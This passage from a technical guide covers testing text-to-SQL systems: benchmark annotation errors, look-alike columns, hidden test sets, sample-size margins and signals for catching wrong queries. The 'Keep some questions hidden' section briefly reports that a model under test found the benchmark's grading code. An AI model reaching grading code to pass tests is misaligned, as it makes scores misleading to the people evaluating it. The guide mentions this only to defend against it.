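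Some systems openly adopt a benchmark's conventions. *MCI-SQL* (2026), which scored 76.4% on BIRD's hidden questions, has a rule that calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born on 31 December 1990, this gives 36 on 1 January 2026, when the person is 35. Jin and colleagues list nine Mini-Dev questions where BIRD uses this formula, and they count it as an error. The rule helps on BIRD but would give wrong ages in a hospital. Together, all of the system's adjustments of this kind added only about 1.6 points on the development questions. For Spider, the developers changed the adjustments to suit that benchmark's style.

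Training can have the same effect without anyone writing a rule. In a review described in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL*, experts corrected 61% of about 2,500 BIRD training questions. An open model trained on the corrected questions was 11% to 16% more accurate on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev than one trained on the originals. The same team had corrected both the training and the test questions, so the model may partly have learned the team's preferences. But it also did 12% to 14% better on two parts of Spider 2.0, which suggests that the other model had learned some bad habits from the original questions.

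People scored 93% on BIRD's hidden questions, which is a reason to doubt the highest error rates. If 37% of the reference answers to those questions were faulty, people must have matched at least 81% of the faulty ones. The hidden questions may have fewer faults than the development set, or many of the faults may not change the result or may be mistakes that a careful person reading the same hint would repeat. Nobody outside the BIRD team can check, because the questions are hidden.

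Developers can use the auditors' lists to check whether a high score on the public questions includes credit for wrong answers. If a system returns editors for the six questions about who posted something, the benchmark gives it credit for using the wrong column, whether it learned the annotators' mistake or made it independently.

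## How can a team test a system on its own database and catch errors in use?

A company's data team has to write its own test to find out whether a system counts revenue the way the finance department does, because BIRD and Spider 2.0 can't show this. A few hundred questions are enough to be useful, although writing the reference queries takes skilled people's time. Once the system is in use, the team also needs ways to check answers to new questions, which have no reference query.

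### Collect real questions

The best test questions are ones people have already asked, whether in chat messages, in requests to analysts or in the system itself. The team should keep the original wording, however vague. Many companies have logs of SQL queries but no record of the questions behind them. At Intel, Bouattour and colleagues had experts describe each logged query in words. But someone who has just read `inv_dt` in a query may write "invoiced in March" where a manager would say "revenue in March", and the expert's wording makes the column too easy to find.

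A random sample of questions shows how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer. The sample will contain few rare questions, such as those asked only at year end or about one department's tables, so the team should add some and report their scores separately. Rare questions are often harder, and including them in the main score would make everyday accuracy look worse than it is.

### Write the reference queries

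Two people who know the data should each write a query for every question without seeing the other's, and then compare the results. If the results differ, either one of them has made a mistake or the question has two readings. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a paper about an analytics agent, suggests that ambiguity is often the reason. In a blind second review of how the agent should respond to 50 test questions, the new labels matched the original ones on 46, and all four disagreements were among the 15 ambiguous questions. If both readings are reasonable, the team can accept either query.

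A finished entry in the test might look like this:

```yaml
question: What was our revenue in March?
reference: sum of amt_net where inv_dt is in March 2026
expected result: 350
acceptable columns: inv_dt; amt_net, or amt_grs divided by 1.2
likely mistakes: order_dt for inv_dt (550); amt_grs with tax left in (420)
```

With the list of acceptable columns, a program can measure column recall without penalising a valid alternative. The likely mistakes help the team diagnose failures. For example, an answer of 550 almost certainly means the system used the order date.

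The team also has to decide in advance whether an extra column in the result makes an answer wrong, because this choice can affect many scores. When Liang and colleagues had a model examine 100 queries that had failed their AskWise test, the returned columns differed from the reference in 46. If the test had ignored column order, only 32 of all 453 such queries would have passed. *Business Truth* counts an extra column as an error, because a program that reads the second column of the result would get the wrong number. A more lenient rule makes sense if only people read the results.

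### Add questions that expose wrong columns

Real questions may not cover every pair of columns that a model could confuse, so the team should write more:

| Purpose | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike dates | "What was the net value of orders placed in March?" | 550 |
| Look-alike amounts | "How much did we invoice in March, including tax?" | 420 |
| Rewording | "What did our March invoices come to, net of tax?" | 350 |
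| Missing data | "How much of March's revenue have customers paid?" | the table has no payments |

Each column in a look-alike pair needs its own test question. A system that always chooses `inv_dt` would answer the manager's revenue question correctly but fail on a question about orders placed in March.

A script can help find these pairs by listing columns with the same data type and similar names or values. *SQLens* (2025), an error-detection system, also checks the database for ambiguity in the data. A model can write new versions of a question from its reference query, as Safarzadeh and colleagues did. But they deliberately kept the wording close to the schema, so their method tests phrasing more than column choice. People in other departments are a better source of wording that avoids the column names.

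### Make wrong columns change the result

A wrong column can return the right result by coincidence. For example, the order date and the invoice date give the same count for March if the company took three orders and invoiced three that month. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different Spider questions whose reference queries returned identical results on the original databases. When they ran the queries on several databases with different contents, only about three of those pairs still matched.

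A query that uses the wrong column can return the right result by coincidence. The team can prevent many of these coincidences by adding rows to a copy of its database. For example, an order placed on 31 March and invoiced on 3 April falls in a different month depending on which date column the query uses. If customers have both a billing region and a shipping region, the copy needs a customer whose regions differ. A program can check the new rows by replacing each column in a reference query with its look-alike and confirming that the result changes.

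The new rows must be realistic for the company, so `amt_grs` should still be 20% above `amt_net`. Someone should also read the queries that fail only on the altered copy. Liu, Qiao and colleagues had a model examine answers that passed on Spider's original databases but failed on the extra ones, and it classed only 26% as real errors. It attributed most of the others to vague questions, unrealistic data or faulty reference queries.

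### Keep some questions hidden

Whoever writes the prompts and column descriptions will revise them until the system passes the test questions. The team therefore needs a second group of questions, perhaps a third of the total, that this person never sees. All versions of a question should go in the same group, or the hidden questions will partly repeat the visible ones. The team also has to keep the answers where a coding agent can't access them, since one model tested during the development of Argo-Bench found the grading code.

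Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, show how a rule can look good on the questions that inspired it and fail on new ones. They studied a commercial system that decides whether to show or withhold each answer. When GPT-5.1's final query for a BIRD question returned no rows, the answer was right less than 7% of the time, so an empty result seemed to be a strong sign of error. They wrote down this rule before testing it on Spider, where 73% of answers with empty results were right.

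### Find the cause with three runs

An overall score doesn't show why a system fails. To narrow down the cause, the team can run the same questions three times, changing only the part of the schema that the model receives. These results are invented:

| Schema in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full schema | 60% |
| Filtered schema | 55% |
| Only the needed columns | 85% |

The filter lowers accuracy by 5 points overall, but it may have fixed 10 questions in every 100 and broken 15. For each question it broke, the team should check whether the filter removed a needed column. If it did, the filter should keep more of the schema.

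The 25-point gap between the run with the full schema and the third run, with only the needed columns, is roughly the most that better column selection could add. It probably overstates the benefit, because any perfect selection, including the one in the third run, reveals part of the answer. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of a long schema, look-alike columns and missing definitions.

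A fourth run could add the company's definitions to the full schema. If accuracy rose from 60% to 78%, missing definitions would explain most of the gap, and a better filter would be less urgent.

In the third run, 15% of the answers were still wrong even though the model had the right columns. The cause could be a faulty join, filter or formula, but the team should check the reference queries first.

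The gaps vary across published results. On BIRD, Hou and colleagues gave two systems exactly the tables and columns in the reference queries. TA-SQL rose from 59.7% to 69.1% and C3-SQL from 37.9% to 45.6%, so most of their failures had other causes. At Intel, GPT-4.1 scored 43.3% with only the needed tables and 36.7% with all 25 tables. Adding descriptions to all 25 tables raised its score by more than 26 points, which suggests that unexplained columns were a bigger problem than extra tables.

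A coding agent may have no filter to switch off. The team could remove one of its tools instead, but Khoeurn and colleagues' comparison of a translator and a lookup shows how this can mislead. On one group of tasks, removing the translator lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But the translator was also the agent's only way to see the real column names. With the lookup, which showed the names but wrote no SQL, accuracy was 24.9 points higher than with neither tool, and also higher than with the translator. The translator had helped by revealing names and hurt in other ways, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

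Khoeurn and colleagues also recorded which column names the agent had seen before it submitted its query. A team can get the same information from its agent's log and use it to check whether the agent never found `inv_dt` or found it and still chose `order_dt`.

### How many questions are enough?

A score from a small test could easily have been several points higher or lower with different questions. If a system answers a proportion *p* of *n* random questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

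$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a system that scores 80%, this gives:

| Questions | Margin either way | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 points | 66% to 94% |
| 100 | 8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 4 points | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 2 points | 78% to 82% |

A team needs four times as many questions to halve the margin of error. Intel's test had 30 questions, so its scores of 43.3% and 36.7% differ by only two correct answers.

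The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If 20 of them are about revenue, a system that calculates revenue incorrectly may fail all 20, so the true margin is wider. Agents can also give different answers to the same question, so Khoeurn and colleagues ran every version of their agent three times.

When a team compares two systems, it should give them the same questions. Suppose system A answers 320 of 400 correctly and system B answers 336, a lead of 4 points. If each system had its own 400 questions, the margin on that difference would be about 5 points, and B might simply have had easier ones. With the same questions, the comparison might look like this:

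| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 308 | 12 |
| **A wrong** | 28 | 52 |

Only the 40 questions that one system got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. If the systems were equally good, each would get about 20 of these right. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would happen by chance about one time in sixty, so B is probably better. Reading those 40 questions will also show whether B's advantage comes from its choice of columns.

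### Can a model spot the errors?

Once the system is in use, another model can check each query against the question and the schema. NL2SQL-BUGs measures how well models do this. About half of its queries are wrong, and the six models that Liu and colleagues tested judged queries correctly 75.16% of the time on average. Their accuracy ranged from 71.56% for GPT-4o mini to 76.81% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

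The models were much worse at naming the type of column error. Among queries with each error, they identified mismatched columns in only 19% to 33%, missing columns in 28% to 43%, and redundant columns in 0% to 13%. A model could still have rejected some of these queries for another reason, since most wrong queries contain several errors. *Why, Where, How* (2026) counts a single error in only 110 of 549 wrong queries from the same collection, so correcting the column will often leave the query wrong.

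False alarms are a bigger problem in use than these figures suggest. GPT-4o flagged 85% of the wrong queries, but it flagged about 31% of the correct ones too. If a company's system answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, GPT-4o would, at those rates, flag 85 of the 100 wrong answers and about 280 of the 900 right ones. More than three quarters of its warnings would be false, and users would soon ignore them.

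A model may also be poor at checking its own queries. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorLLM*, tested several ways to find errors in GPT-4o's queries on BIRD, of which about 56% were correct. When simply asked to check its own queries, GPT-4o classified 54.6% of them correctly, slightly fewer than if it had labelled them all correct. A smaller model they trained to recognise errors classified 81.2% correctly. Checking whether a query ran caught only 3% of the wrong ones.

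Letting the reviewer rewrite queries is riskier than only letting it flag them. In the same study, one self-correction method lowered a stronger system's accuracy from 71.4% to 61.3% because it made many correct queries wrong.

### Which signals work best?

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared several warning signs. GPT-4o mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and each signal then scored the most common query. The measure is the probability that a correct query gets a higher score than a wrong one, with 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect signal:

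| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Agreement among the eight results | 0.61 |
| The model's own probability for its query | 0.67 |
| Agreement among the eight query texts | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o as reviewer | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reviewer | 0.78 |
| Both reviewers combined | 0.82 |

The two reviewers did better together because they made different mistakes. Adding the schema to the question and query made almost no difference for one reviewer, but adding BIRD's written hint raised its score from 0.69 to 0.72. A team should therefore give its reviewer the company's definitions.

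Even the combined signal was far from reliable. When Richardson used it to answer only the 27% of questions that looked safest, 24% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4o mini had answered fewer than half of all the questions correctly, so a more accurate system would leave fewer errors for the signal to catch.

Richardson also trained smaller reviewer models on 6,400 labelled queries. They scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training but only about 0.66 on new ones. This drop matters less to a company with one database, if it can label enough examples from that database for training.

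Newer models have been tested less. Venkat and Anjali asked GPT-5.1 to estimate how likely its answers were to be right. Averaging that estimate with agreement among five answers scored 0.84 on Spider, compared with 0.75 for agreement alone. Another model judged which answers were correct, and people checked only ten of them. None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, which are probably better reviewers.

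A team should test its reviewer on real errors its own system has made. Venkat and Anjali planted mistakes in correct answers, such as a wrong time period or a nonexistent table, and the commercial system withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the type of mistake. It withheld only 44% of GPT-5.1's real wrong answers on BIRD, along with 36% of the right ones.

### Why several queries can agree on the same wrong column

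Agreement is a popular check because it needs no labelled data. The system asks the model for several queries, runs them all and returns the most common result. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which uses 16 attempts, argues that correct queries tend to return the same result, while the results of wrong ones tend to vary.

Comparing repeated attempts works for random errors, but a wrong column is often a systematic mistake because every attempt uses the same model, question and schema. If `order_dt` looks like the best match for "revenue in March", most attempts will use it and return the same wrong total, 550.

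Whether voting reduces errors depends on how those errors are spread across questions. Suppose a model's queries are wrong 30% of the time, and the system takes a majority vote among five. If every question carries the same 30% risk and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 16% of questions. If instead the model is wrong 90% of the time on a third of the questions and never on the rest, its average error rate is still 30%, but the majority is wrong on 33% of questions, slightly more than with a single query.

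In Venkat and Anjali's test on BIRD, at least four of the five results matched for 79% of questions. About 81% of those answers were right, compared with 73% overall. More than half of all wrong answers passed this check.

They also give an illustrative case in which a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The model counts the sites whose location column names that state and returns 2. The true answer is 213. The model's count is too low because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state at the start of each site's identifier. If asked again, the same model would probably return 2 again.

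Adding a different kind of check to voting can recover some of these cases. *DPC* (2026) does this and picked a correct query for 21.4% of the questions where the majority was wrong. Its accuracy fell 3 points on questions where the majority was right. A model from another provider may also help, but it won't have the information that the location column was abandoned unless someone documents it.

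### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal calculations may show that it is likely to choose a wrong column before it writes any SQL. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model to list the tables and columns that a question needs. The model's stated probabilities did not distinguish right choices from wrong ones, because they were close to 100% for both.

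One method trains small classifiers on the intermediate numbers that the model's hidden layers compute before each piece of output. The classifiers learn to recognise where the model's list of columns first departs from the correct one. When they detect such a point, the system can stop or ask a person whether a particular column is relevant.

On BIRD, the model listed exactly the right columns for 75.3% of questions without the detector. With the detector, it gave a list for 64.5% of questions, and 97.4% of those lists were exactly right. It declined the other 35.5%, which included questions it would have got right (13.5% of all questions). This is the most direct evidence that a system can detect when it has chosen the wrong columns, but the detector needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

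Some methods guarantee a maximum error rate, but the guarantee depends on accurate labels. Liu, Qiao and colleagues set a threshold for withholding answers that should have limited wrong answers to 10% of questions, using results from Spider's original databases as the labels. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the true rates were 20% and 17%. A team that sets such a threshold should therefore use examples that people have checked.

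### Show users the columns, and keep checking

The system can also show which columns it used in words the user understands, such as "Revenue is the net value of orders, excluding tax, by invoice date." In Chen and colleagues' user study, people judged whether tables and columns were relevant to a question. The final column lists were exactly right 93.3% of the time with beginners' answers and 95.8% with experts' answers. But like clarifying questions, this check works only if the user knows the right definition.

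For terms with an official definition, a program that checks each query against the rules, like GROUND's, is more reliable than checking whether repeated attempts agree. The program can withhold any revenue figure whose query doesn't read `inv_dt`, even when every attempt uses `order_dt`.

An expert should also review a random sample of answers every week, including ones that no check has flagged, and add any mistakes to the test. Even if the expert reviews 50 unflagged answers and finds no errors, as many as 6% of all unflagged answers could still be wrong.
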